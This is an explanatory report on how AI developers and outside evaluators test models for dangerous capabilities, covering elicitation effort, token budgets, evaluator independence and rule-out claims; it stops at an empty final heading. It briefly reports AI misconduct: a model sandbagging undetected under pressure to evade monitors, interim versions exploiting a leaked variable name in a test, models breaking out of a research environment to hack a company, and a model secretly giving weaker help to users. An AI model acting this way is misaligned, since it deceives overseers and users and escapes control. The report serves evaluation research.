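# Independence and elicitation effort in developer-run dangerous capability evaluations

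## What is a dangerous capability evaluation, and who runs it?

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm. The companies that build the most capable models run these tests before release, and often during development, and use the results to decide how strong a model's safeguards should be and whether to release it. Most of the tests cover help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI research that a model does on its own, which could speed up the development of even more capable systems. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy for handling severe risks, covers all three areas.

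A dangerous capability evaluation measures what a model could do if someone bypassed its refusals. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) defines a safety evaluation differently, as a measure of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, that is, whether it responds well to requests. A model that refuses every question about growing a virus may still be able to answer, so testers often use a "helpful-only" version that wasn't trained to refuse.

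### The kinds of test

The cheapest kind of evaluation is a question set. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, supplies one with 322 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments. A model gets credit for a question only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), 36 virologists averaged 22.1% on these questions, and GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 55.78%.

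For cyberattacks, testers rely on capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model has to break into a computer system and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag, as proof. One of OpenAI's sets has 22 of these tasks, nearly all built on flaws that were unknown to the public. Astra captured 10 flags, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, captured one. A cyber range is larger, a simulated network through which the model must find its own route. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research body, has built a range called Zero Energy, which AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes as a company network with no deliberately planted way in. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 tests, GPT-6 Astra completed 11 before an unrelated fault stopped the last one, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed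 every time.

Both are agent tasks in the broad sense, since the model acts in steps instead of answering once. Developers also use agent tasks to measure how well a model can do AI research. In one, OpenAI gives a model five hours, internet access and a single high-end graphics processor to improve a small open language model by training it further.

An uplift trial measures how much a model helps people with a task. The experimenters might give one group of beginners a chat model and another group only a search engine, then compare how far each group gets with the same laboratory procedure. Such trials come closest to measuring what a government or a developer wants to know, but they are slow. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, AISI sorts its testing into tiers, from automated tests that take a few days to uplift trials and full expert red teaming (specialists probing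 a model by hand) that can take several weeks. It also warns against making strong claims from automated tests alone. Even so, conclusions about a model's danger often depend heavily on question sets. OpenAI treats Astra as dangerous enough in biology to need extra safeguards, largely because of its scores on such sets, and concedes that further uplift studies in the laboratory might change that conclusion.

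### From a test to a decision

A developer's safety framework sets thresholds, which are levels of capability at which the developer has said it will add safeguards or hold back a model. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes OpenAI's two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at the High level could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a model at the Critical level could open unprecedented new ones. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development. In cybersecurity, a model counts as Critical if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them without human help.

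On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that internal tests over the previous few days had left it unable to rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It had not established that Astra was at that level, but because of the uncertainty it paused internal work with the model that did not yet meet stricter security rules and began monitoring all agentic use.

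The testing continued for more than three weeks. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark of 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. OpenAI distrusted the score because Astra's training data might have included the flaws. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the intended flaw but recalled a different published one and used that instead. The company therefore assembled 20 flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. It also had Astra attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, with experts who could supervise the model but not advise it. Astra produced working attacks on both. On September 1, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the Critical threshold.

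OpenAI released Astra two days later with a system card, the report a developer publishes alongside a model that covers its safety tests. In the meantime, OpenAI had delayed parts of the model's development and release, trained it to refuse harmful cyber requests more reliably, and added monitoring that can stop a task midway. At first, it also let only a small group of testers use the model for advanced cybersecurity work.

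Outsiders supplied some of the evidence, but OpenAI wrote the thresholds, chose the tests, built several of them, ran most of them and interpreted the scores. Its Safety Advisory Group then made a recommendation, and its leadership decided that the safeguards were sufficient. The cyber verdict was the most severe available, so the result was unfavorable to OpenAI. The case shows how many of the steps happen inside one company.

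In biology, by contrast, OpenAI concluded that it need not treat Astra as Critical, because the model crossed the threshold on none of the four tests for that level. This is a rule-out claim, meaning a claim that test results show a model lacks a dangerous capability. OpenAI calls all four thresholds preliminary. It set three of them after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and noted for each that a threshold was difficult to set. On the remaining test, which requires a model to predict which variants of a virus shell will assemble properly, Astra scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600.

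### What a success and a failure can prove

Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability. AISI lists the usual methods: better prompts, better settings, further training on similar tasks, ways around the model's safeguards, and a scaffold. A scaffold is the software around a model that lets it act in steps, use tools and keep track of its work. Testers also set a token budget, the total text a model may read and produce in one attempt at a task (a token is a word or a piece of one). If testers do this badly or with too few resources, the test shows less than the model can do under realistic conditions, which is called under-elicitation.

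This means that testers learn more from a success than from a failure. A successful attack on a browser proves that the model can carry one out, while a failure shows only that it did not do so with these prompts, this scaffold and this budget. Astra produced its first working attack on the browser after 29 hours. If the experts had stopped the run after a day, they would have recorded a failure for a model with the same ability. Irregular, a security company that also tested Astra, saw no successful attack on fully hardened targets in its own challenges. That result does not disprove the ability OpenAI's experts had already observed, though the two teams may have meant slightly different things by "hardened".

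A model can also fail questions by refusing to answer them. Astra scored 63.33% on 60 questions about the practical know-how behind biological weapons, below OpenAI's 80% threshold, but many of its misses were refusals. When OpenAI counted those refusals as successes, as a precaution, the score rose to 90%, above the threshold.

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that tests can set a lower bound on a model's ability but not an upper bound, because nobody has a principled method for telling whether testers have drawn out everything the model can do. OpenAI acknowledges the lower bound in its system card, which describes its evaluations as "a lower bound on potential capabilities", but ruling out a capability requires an upper bound.

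Barnett and Thiergart grant that where the worry is misuse by people, testers need only get more out of the model than any attacker could, even if they don't find the limit of its abilities. Testers may well have the means to do this, such as a helpful-only version or the option of training the model further on dangerous tasks, provided that no attacker can steal the model and do the same. If such testers try hard and fail, that is some evidence that attackers would fail too. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that anyone meets this standard at present, and think it extremely likely that current evaluations miss important routes to harm or under-elicit the model's capabilities. AISI wrote that it had a long way to go before it could claim to reach what a well-motivated actor could achieve. This reasoning also doesn't apply where the worry is a model acting on its own account, since such a model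 might use abilities that no human tester had found.

The argument implies that a model's failure to show a dangerous capability is evidence roughly in proportion to the effort made to elicit it. Readers who can't see how much effort was made can't tell how much weight to give the failure.

Successes need checking as well. Besides the memorised flaws in ExploitBench, OpenAI found a leak in a test where the model had to identify which of five designed proteins would bind to a target. Nobody had told the model how many were correct, but some interim versions worked it out from a variable name in the test software that contained "single_true". Testers can also inflate a score by tuning their prompts and scaffold on the test tasks themselves, so AISI keeps separate tasks for tuning and testing. Even without these problems, a success shows only that the model can do the task as set, which is usually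 a harmless stand-in for the dangerous task.

A model might also underperform on purpose, which is known as sandbagging. OpenAI found that Astra could do this without detection in tests that pushed it to evade the company's monitors. Extra effort by the tester will bring out abilities that the tester had failed to elicit, but it may not stop a model from sandbagging.

### Who runs the tests

Developers do most of the testing. They have every version of the model and employ the people who know best how to get results from it, but they also have a stake in the outcome.

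An outside evaluator is an organisation that tests a model it did not develop. Some, such as Irregular, are paid contractors. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names the consultancy Accenture among the evaluators of its Claude models. A nonprofit with early access may do similar work without payment. In October 2026 Anthropic began to give a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, access similar to an employee's, and METR is to publish its findings. OpenAI had promised outside researchers similar access, though NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes its pilot as much more restrictive.

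Early access can be brief. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives the dates for one round: access on October 26, preliminary findings on October 30, updated versions of the model on November 6, a final report on November 13 and public release on November 17. SecureBio still found and reported that an early version of the model, with OpenAI's separate filtering software switched off, rarely refused requests for help in evading screening. In response, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every one. The versions with full production safeguards had refused such requests throughout.

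Government institutes can draw on knowledge that companies and nonprofits lack, especially about national security threats. They can also get unusual access to models. For example, AISI ran Zero Energy with the models' cyber safeguards disabled, so the results reflect the models' underlying ability rather than what a member of the public would get.

After release, anyone with an account can test a model without asking permission. However, they normally get the public version, safeguards included, and their results come too late to affect the launch. Gray Swan, a company that specialises in attacks on AI systems, runs each new release through its own private benchmarks and publishes every result in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Several of these benchmarks measure how often an attacker's prompts get past a model's safeguards, rather than the model's knowledge. Companies that test models after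 release can also work with developers, as Gray Swan did with OpenAI on the robustness tests in Astra's system card.

Whoever runs the test chooses its settings, and critics often describe a developer's choices as "favourable" to itself. The word can mean two opposite things. Some settings lower a danger score, such as a small token budget, a single attempt, or counting refusals as failures. Others raise a performance score for a product announcement, such as a large token budget, several attempts and the developer's best scaffold. The same number can serve both purposes. Astra fixed 78.05% of a set of real bugs from OpenAI's own research experiments, which would appeal to anyone buying a coding assistant. The figure also measures how close the model has come to the High threshold for AI self-improvement, and OpenAI judged it too low to meet that threshold.

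## Which result would a developer prefer?

Developers have reasons to want either a low or a high danger score, and critics have accused them of seeking both. Which reasons are stronger depends on the company, the test and how close the model is to a threshold.

### Reasons to want a low score

A developer loses time and money when its model crosses a threshold. *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026) reported in August that some of OpenAI's largest training runs were on hold while the company put new safety controls in place. OpenAI said it was adding the controls because of the cyber risk from Astra and a July incident in which other OpenAI models broke out of a research environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

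Safeguards can also make a product worse. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the model gave deliberately weaker help with some AI research without telling users. According to *Behold Mythos!*, a DeepLearning.AI article, the policy analyst Dean Ball called this "shockingly hostile". Anthropic quickly changed the model to openly refuse such requests or pass them to a less capable model.

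Developers also have to consider how the government might respond to a finding of danger. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes an executive order of June 2 that invites developers to submit certain advanced models for up to 30 days of federal review before release. The review is voluntary and focuses on cyber capabilities and national security. Ten days after the executive order, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two most powerful models. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours. The restriction was temporary, but it showed developers how much they can lose from a finding of danger.

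In the same dispute, David Sacks, an investor and former White House AI adviser, openly accused Anthropic of playing down a danger. He said that a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards, that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or pull the model, and that it had "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety". Anthropic replied that the tester had found only a few minor vulnerabilities. It said that the government had known about them before the release and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had them too.

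### Reasons to want a high score

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but declined to release it to the public, warning that the model's hacking skills could have severe consequences. It gave access to organisations including Microsoft, Apple and JPMorgan Chase so that they could find and fix flaws in their own systems. Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* reports that Altman, who runs OpenAI, accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* quotes milder doubts from Peter Swire, a cybersecurity professor at Georgia Tech, who called the announcement "a PR success, if nothing else", and Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who said that organisations rarely suffer commercially for predicting calamity.

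Anthropic's sales fit Martin's remark. Kahn cites a Bloomberg report that the company's annual revenue rate rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in August, while it prepared for a possible stock market listing. Nobody knows what Anthropic would have earned without the warnings, or with an immediate release. The restricted release also had a cost. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* puts the usage credits for participants at $100 million. The credits could be a sacrifice, a way of winning large customers, or both.

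In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of AI companies, sees a routine he calls "scare, hype, release." He traces it to 2019, when OpenAI described its model GPT-2 as too dangerous to release. Several people behind that announcement later moved to Anthropic, including Dario Amodei, now its chief executive. Anthropic did release a Mythos-class model to the public on June 9, two months after withholding the first (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*).

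The timing of the release is weak evidence that Anthropic exaggerated the danger, because a company that had needed two months to build safeguards would also have released the model eventually, and the public version did have safeguards. AISI's tests are better evidence. AISI had early access and found that Mythos succeeded at expert-level hacking tasks 73% of the time, while no model could complete those tasks before April 2025. AISI also noted that the model had faced almost no defences, so the result shows that Anthropic did not invent the ability but doesn't support the most alarming claims.

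A high score can also support a call for regulation. In October 2025 Sacks, then still at the White House, said that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture here means scaring the government into adopting rules that only a large company can easily meet. A week later, in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, Amodei (2025) pointed out that Anthropic had supported SB 53, a California law that exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. When Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026, Amodei answered that the company tries to propose rules that slow the leading developers and favour smaller ones.

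So within a year Sacks accused the same company of exaggerating the dangers of AI and of ignoring a danger in its own product. Both charges could be true, because a company might want the public to worry about AI in general and still want to sell its current model.

A developer would probably prefer a model that tests well enough to impress customers but stays just below the next threshold. Once a company has built the safeguards for one level, another score at that level creates little extra work. The developer's temptation to get a low score should therefore be greatest at the next threshold, which for OpenAI in biology is Critical.

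### Four explanations of a weak test

A developer that tests a model badly and publishes a reassuring score may well have preferred that score, but the preference alone doesn't explain the weak test. Someone may have weakened the test on purpose, or honest testers may have accepted the result too easily because it suited them. The testers may also have run out of time or money, or made a mistake. These explanations predict different things, but they look the same to a reader of the system card.

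If testers weakened the test on purpose, someone at the company knows of a better one. The company's files would contain stronger results or a stronger scaffold that the system card leaves out. More time and money wouldn't raise the score, because the testers would keep using the weak setup.

Motivated judgement can bias a result without anyone hiding anything. People tend to check an unwelcome result more carefully than a welcome one, so a tester who sees an alarming score looks for a leak in the test, while one who sees a low score may simply accept it. Each decision can look reasonable on its own. This bias should shrink if testers have to settle their methods before they see any results, but someone deliberately seeking a low score could still design a weak test in advance.

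A shortage of time or money should affect slow and expensive tests, such as uplift trials, the most and question sets the least. It should also lower scores on product benchmarks that the company runs in the same rushed weeks, and extra resources should raise scores whether or not the company likes the result. However, managers choose the schedule and the budget. If a company can afford to train a leading model but gives its testers only a few days, the shortage may itself result from motivated judgement by its managers.

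Plain mistakes can raise or lower a score. The leaked variable name in OpenAI's protein test, for example, raised scores. A developer that finds a mistake should correct it even when the new score is unwelcome. An outsider who writes new code should get a different score, since rerunning the developer's code should only reproduce the mistake.

Mistakes in how agent tests are set up or scored probably lower scores more often than they raise them, since a broken tool or a misread answer turns a success into a failure. So a series of dangerous capability scores that are all lower than they should be doesn't prove the developer is biased. Comparing these tests with benchmarks on which the developer wanted to do well would help. If the uncorrected mistakes are mainly in the dangerous capability tests, the developer is probably looking harder for mistakes in the other benchmarks.

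*Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (Chan, 2024) describes a case that could fit several of these explanations. OpenAI tested whether GPT-4 helped people plan a biological attack, and split the task into five parts: devising the threat, obtaining materials, growing the agent, preparing it and releasing it. Experts did better with access to GPT-4 on all five parts, and students did better on three. OpenAI treated the parts as five separate tests and applied a statistical correction, because running more tests makes it more likely that one looks positive by chance. The correction lowered the usual 5% cutoff to 1% for each test, and OpenAI reported no statistically significant effect. Chan, who works on model evaluations, objects that the parts belong to a single task, and that adding them together gives a significant effect for experts.

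The correction is standard, so OpenAI's analysts may have applied it out of habit. They may also have questioned it less because the answer was reassuring, or picked it for that reason. Chan gives another example from OpenAI, in which the choice of method raised a score. When the company announced GPT-4o, it advertised a score of 88.7% on a test of general knowledge. It had prompted the model to reason step by step, but presented the result next to scores that other models had achieved without such prompting. Under the same conditions as the others, GPT-4o scored 87.2%. In both cases the choice favoured OpenAI, as we would expect from motivated judgement or intent. But Chan was collecting misleading claims, so two that favour the company are weak evidence of a general pattern, and Chan grants that exaggeration need not be deliberate.

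### How large a shortfall can a rule-out claim survive?

Whatever the cause of a weak test, its effect on a rule-out claim is the same. Let R be the score that the developer reports. Let C be the reachable score, the one that a skilled and well-resourced user could get from the same model on the same test. The difference between them is the shortfall, G:

R = C − G

A rule-out claim at a threshold T says that C is below T. Since C equals R + G, the claim is true only if

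R + G < T

A published score below the threshold does not establish that the model's reachable score is also below it. Suppose a model scores 20% on a test with a threshold of 35%. If that score falls 10 percentage points short of what the model can reach, the reachable score is 30% and the claim that the model is below the threshold holds. If the shortfall is 20 points, the reachable score is 40% and the claim is false. The developer publishes 20% in both cases, although the claim fails once the shortfall reaches 15 points.

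The margin is smaller in OpenAI's virus-shell test. Astra scored 0.528, and it stays below the Critical threshold only if better elicitation would have added less than 0.072. G can also be negative if leaks or memorised answers have inflated the score.

A developer doesn't have to know G exactly. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, defines a capability evaluation as a procedure that yields an upper bound, and accepts imperfect elicitation if a safety margin covers the difference. In the example above, a developer that could show G was at most 12 points would have made its case, since 32% is below 35%.

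For misuse by people, Redwood Research proposes to justify the bound by comparing labour and skill. A team of 100 full-time contractors probably includes more people, and more skilled people, than all the lone terrorists who might try the same thing. Such a bound can go out of date, because C rises when researchers publish better scaffolds or training methods, while the reported score stays the same. Any developer can repeat the test, and one that keeps the model on its own servers can respond to the new result, but a developer can't take back a model that the public has downloaded.

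Developers rarely state G, partly because they can't observe it directly. To measure it, they would have to elicit the model better, and the better result would become the new R, with its own unknown shortfall. An outsider who puts more effort into eliciting the same model can measure part of G afterwards. A developer can sometimes put a limit on one component of G. When OpenAI counted Astra's refusals on the 60 questions about weapons know-how as successes, it allowed for a shortfall of up to 16 questions, or nearly 27 percentage points, from refusals alone.

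Developers also have little to gain from naming a figure, because a large one would undo the rule-out claim and an outsider could prove a small one wrong. Readers can seldom work out the figure themselves. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that public information rarely gives the precise conditions of an evaluation or reveals whether a company softened or withheld negative findings.

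### What drug trials suggest

Medicine has much better data on whether a sponsor's interests affect results. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017), a Cochrane review, combined 75 papers that each compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. Together the papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

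Lundh and colleagues reported the differences as risk ratios. A ratio of 1.27 means an outcome is 27% more common in industry-sponsored studies, so if 50 of 100 other studies favoured a product, about 64 of 100 industry-sponsored studies would.

| Outcome | Risk ratio, industry against other sponsors | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on whether the product works | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
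| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Conclusions that agree with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

Standard quality checks did not explain the difference. Industry studies did as well as the others on how they assigned patients to groups, followed them up and reported outcomes, and better on blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who received which treatment. An earlier review, *Pharmaceutical industry sponsorship and research outcome and quality*, also found no sign of poorer methods in industry studies. It suggested that companies had picked weak rival treatments for comparison and left some results unpublished.

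Sponsored trials might also favor the sponsor's drug because companies fund trials of better drugs. To account for this, Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, compared trials that tested the same psychiatric drugs against the same rivals but had different sponsors. Effexor beat Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials funded only by Effexor's maker, and in one of the three with other funding. Across the sample, a drug looked 49% more effective when its maker sponsored the trial. Unpublished trials accounted for most of the effect, which was smaller once medical journals required companies to register trials in advance. Oostrom found no evidence that sponsors had designed their trials differently in the features that the data recorded.

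AI developers resemble these sponsors in some ways. They have a stake in the result, and they make choices that a quality checklist might miss. A developer that picks a basic scaffold is much like a drug company that tests its drug against a weak rival treatment. In both cases, the test can be competent in every other respect and still favour the company. Developers also write their own conclusions, and Lundh and colleagues found that conclusions strayed further from the results in industry-sponsored studies than in other studies.

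But the size of the effect in drug trials can't be used to estimate its size in AI evaluations. A drug company nearly always wants its product to look good, while an AI developer may want either result. Drug companies could also leave whole trials unpublished. That is harder for a developer that issues a system card with each major model, although it can still leave out individual runs. On the other hand, Oostrom studied double-blind trials with standard outcomes, so sponsors had less freedom than an AI developer has in choosing prompts, tools and budgets.

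A drug company that runs a small or sloppy trial will often fail to show that its drug works, so it has a commercial reason to test well. A developer that wants to rule out a danger has no such reason, because a sloppy test usually finds no danger. The closest match in medicine is the search for side effects, which a small trial can easily miss. Lundh and colleagues had only four papers on harms, and the confidence interval is too wide to show whether sponsorship made any difference.

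## How much do token budgets and repeated attempts change a score?

The token budget is one of the easiest test settings to study, because a tester can run a model once with a very large budget, record how many tokens it used to solve each task, and work out what it would have scored with a smaller budget. AISI has done much of this work. Larger budgets raised scores a great deal on its hacking tasks but hardly at all on some tests in other fields.

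### Why a fixed budget stops the longest tasks first

A model working on an agent task uses tokens at every step as it reads the result of its last command, reasons about it and writes the next one. When the total reaches the budget, the software ends the attempt, and the tester records a failure even if the model was still making progress. A model may therefore run out of tokens on a task that takes many steps, no matter how capable it is, while a task that takes few steps ends long before the limit.

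AISI's *More compute, more capability* compared the fewest tokens any model had needed to solve a task with the time a skilled person would take, using 78 of AISI's own hacking tasks and 211 software tasks from METR. The two rose roughly in proportion. A one-minute task took thousands of tokens, an hour-long task took millions, and a week's work runs into billions. Because the comparison used the successful attempt with the fewest tokens for each task, the pattern suggests that longer tasks really require more work and doesn't just reflect wasted tokens. Individual tasks varied a lot around the trend.

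A budget of 2.5 million tokens gives a model a full attempt at a task that takes a person ten minutes, perhaps a cramped attempt at one that takes an hour, and no real chance at one that takes 20 hours. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that a model using more tokens on a bigger task isn't getting a special boost, because bigger tasks take people more work too. On that view, setting a low token budget for a long task is like giving a person far too little time to finish it.

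Testers can show the effect of the budget by plotting a curve. Each attempt counts as zero until the model first gives a correct answer, and as one from then on. The height of the curve at a budget of t tokens is therefore

success at t = (attempts solved within t tokens) ÷ (all attempts)

A published score is a single point on the curve of score against token budget. Suppose two models both score 20% at 2 million tokens. At 50 million, the first would still score 20% but the second would reach 45%, a difference the published scores don't show. If the curve is still rising where the test stops, the score is only a lower bound on what the model can do. METR (2026), in a note on ways to measure ability, accepts a single score where the curve flattens early, but adds that a model whose curve never flattens has no plateau score to report.

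Small-budget results estimated from a long run may differ from the results of a run that was given only the small budget. As METR also notes, someone who expects to work for a week will plan differently from someone who expects to work for a day, and a model that knows its budget might do the same, though nobody knows how large this effect is.

The budget also changes how fast AI seems to be improving. AISI tracks progress with a time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For the best recent models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lifted the estimated horizon from about 2 hours to about 14. The upward trend over the past year was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget, because newer models made better use of the extra tokens. The 14-hour figure is shaky, since the longest task in the suite was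 12 hours when AISI described it in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

AISI explained in that earlier post that it chose the 2.5-million-token cap to keep results comparable over time, and because without it the best models succeeded too often for AISI to calculate a horizon. It acknowledged that the cap understates what models can do. A low budget isn't in itself a sign of bias, since AISI has no model to sell and had a good reason for its low budget. But a test designed to compare models over time can't also show that a model is below a danger threshold.

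### Seven benchmarks at larger budgets

The broadest evidence comes from *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at AISI and two universities. They tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026, three from Anthropic and three from OpenAI, on five benchmarks. These covered command-line work (TerminalBench), software repair (SWE-Bench Pro), advanced mathematics (FrontierMath), medical conversations (HealthBench) and expert knowledge across many subjects (Humanity's Last Exam). The researchers also used AISI's existing hacking data, from 71 capture-the-flag tasks with ten models and from one cyber range with five.

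Every model had the same simple scaffold and between 5 million and 30 million tokens per attempt on the five main benchmarks. When a model's context window filled up, the software replaced the earlier steps with a summary so the model could continue. A model could submit up to 999 answers within one attempt, but the attempt ended early if it kept submitting the same one.

Each model was allowed five attempts at each task with feedback and five without. With feedback, the model was told whether each answer was correct, and it stopped once it had a correct one. On HealthBench, which gives partial credit, it was told its score instead. Without feedback, it was told only that its answer had been saved. The table gives the average gain over the largest budget that testers typically use for each benchmark.

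| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Budget in the study | Gain with feedback (points) | Gain without feedback (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.9 | 11.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 15.5 | 8.3 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.5 | 0.1 |

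The rows aren't directly comparable because the budgets grew by different amounts: TerminalBench's rose by just over a third, and HealthBench's more than 600-fold. Averaged across the two conditions, the gain per tenfold increase in tokens was about 12 points for FrontierMath, 9 for TerminalBench, 6 for Humanity's Last Exam, 1 for SWE-Bench Pro and 0.1 for HealthBench. TerminalBench looks almost flat in the table only because testers already give it a generous budget. AISI's *More compute, more capability* starts from a lower budget and reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%.

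The averages also hide large differences between models, and the FrontierMath result rests on just 12 problems.

McFadyen and colleagues called a curve flat if, at the rate of its final doubling, a tenfold increase in tokens would add less than one percentage point. By that standard, all six models on TerminalBench and all ten on the capture-the-flag tasks were still improving when their tokens ran out. On HealthBench, all six had flattened within the typical budget. The other benchmarks gave mixed results. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models flattened early, while the later ones mostly kept improving.

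Newer models did better than older ones at large budgets mainly because they could solve harder tasks and solved them more consistently. Needing fewer tokens helped only in some fields. A budget that was ample for last year's model can therefore be too small for this year's. If a developer keeps the same budget from one release to the next, the shortfall G from the previous section can grow without anyone deciding to weaken the test.

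Readers often can't tell whether this has happened. McFadyen and colleagues looked at 61 published sources of results on the five main benchmarks and found that 42 gave no token limit.

### Hacking with 50 or 100 million tokens

Until late 2025, testers had some reason to keep token budgets small. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, extra tokens rarely changed hacking results before then, because models lost track of what they had done or couldn't recover from a mistake. AISI and Irregular then ran models from before and during November 2025 on their own private hacking tasks, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt at AISI and 1,000 turns at Irregular. They found that recent models could benefit from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

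The price of tokens is a weak reason for a small budget on tests like these, because even the larger attempts were cheap. At AISI's limit, an attempt cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Irregular's attempts averaged from under $1 on easy tasks to $20 on most hard ones, and a few tasks came close to $100. At $10 an attempt, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550 per model. AISI warns that costs add up over many tasks and repeats, and long attempts also take time.

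In their study, AISI and Irregular couldn't fully separate the effect of the models from that of the scaffolds, and they had too few attempts to estimate success rates precisely.

Capture-the-flag tasks mostly test one skill at a time, so AISI also built a simulated company network, or cyber range, called The Last Ones. The model starts with a foothold in the network and has to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. It must survey the network, exploit weaknesses, steal passwords, move from machine to machine and reverse-engineer programs. AISI divides the attack into 32 steps and counts how many a model completes, so a failed attempt still shows how far the model got. AISI first estimated that a human expert would need 14 hours for the whole attack, and later raised the estimate to 20.

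AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on this range and on a smaller one that simulates an industrial control system. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and AISI saw no plateau. This gain required no special skill from the person running the model. At 10 million tokens, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, completed 9.8 steps on average. A 59% improvement would bring that to 15.6, which fits the average of 16 that AISI reported for the same model at 100 million tokens in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. On the industrial range, even the newest models averaged fewer than two of seven steps.

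No model that AISI tested finished the range The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. If AISI had stopped every attempt at 10 million, all of the models would have seemed unable to finish it, including Claude Mythos Preview, the first to do so. But larger budgets eventually stop helping. In the data that McFadyen and colleagues used, the scores of two of five models levelled off before 100 million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, had probably reached the limit of its ability, while Mythos Preview was already completing most of the steps.

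The range is also easier to attack than a real target because it has no active defenders and there is no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm.

### Where a rising curve crosses a threshold

To show why token budgets matter for safety decisions, AISI and Irregular give the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million. AISI found that the success rates it measured rose by about the same number of percentage points each time the budget doubled. This pattern can be used to estimate the example model's success rate at budgets between 2 million and 50 million tokens.

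Going from 2 million to 50 million tokens is a 25-fold increase. The number of doublings in a 25-fold increase is

log₂(25) ≈ 4.64

Success rises by 25 percentage points over those doublings, so each doubling adds

25 ÷ 4.64 ≈ 5.4 points

Now suppose that the developer has set a danger threshold at 20%. The model starts at 5% and needs another 15 points, which takes 15 ÷ 5.4 ≈ 2.8 doublings. It crosses the threshold at

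2 million × 2^2.8 ≈ 14 million tokens

A developer that tests this model at 10 million tokens gets a score of about 17.5% and can report that the model is below the threshold. At 20 million tokens, the score is about 23% and the developer has to add safeguards. Either report would be accurate. If 30% is the reachable score C, the shortfall G is 12.5 points at 10 million tokens and 7 points at 20 million.

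Each doubling of the budget takes more tokens than the one before. The first 5.4 points in this example take an extra 2 million tokens, while the next 5.4 points after 30% would take an extra 50 million. Testers therefore have a fair reason to stop somewhere, but they can estimate what they are leaving out by extending the line to the budget that a determined attacker could afford. The estimate may be wrong, because scores can rise faster or slower than the line beyond the last measurement, and AISI is still working on ways to predict the results of large-budget runs from small-budget ones.

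### Ten attempts instead of one

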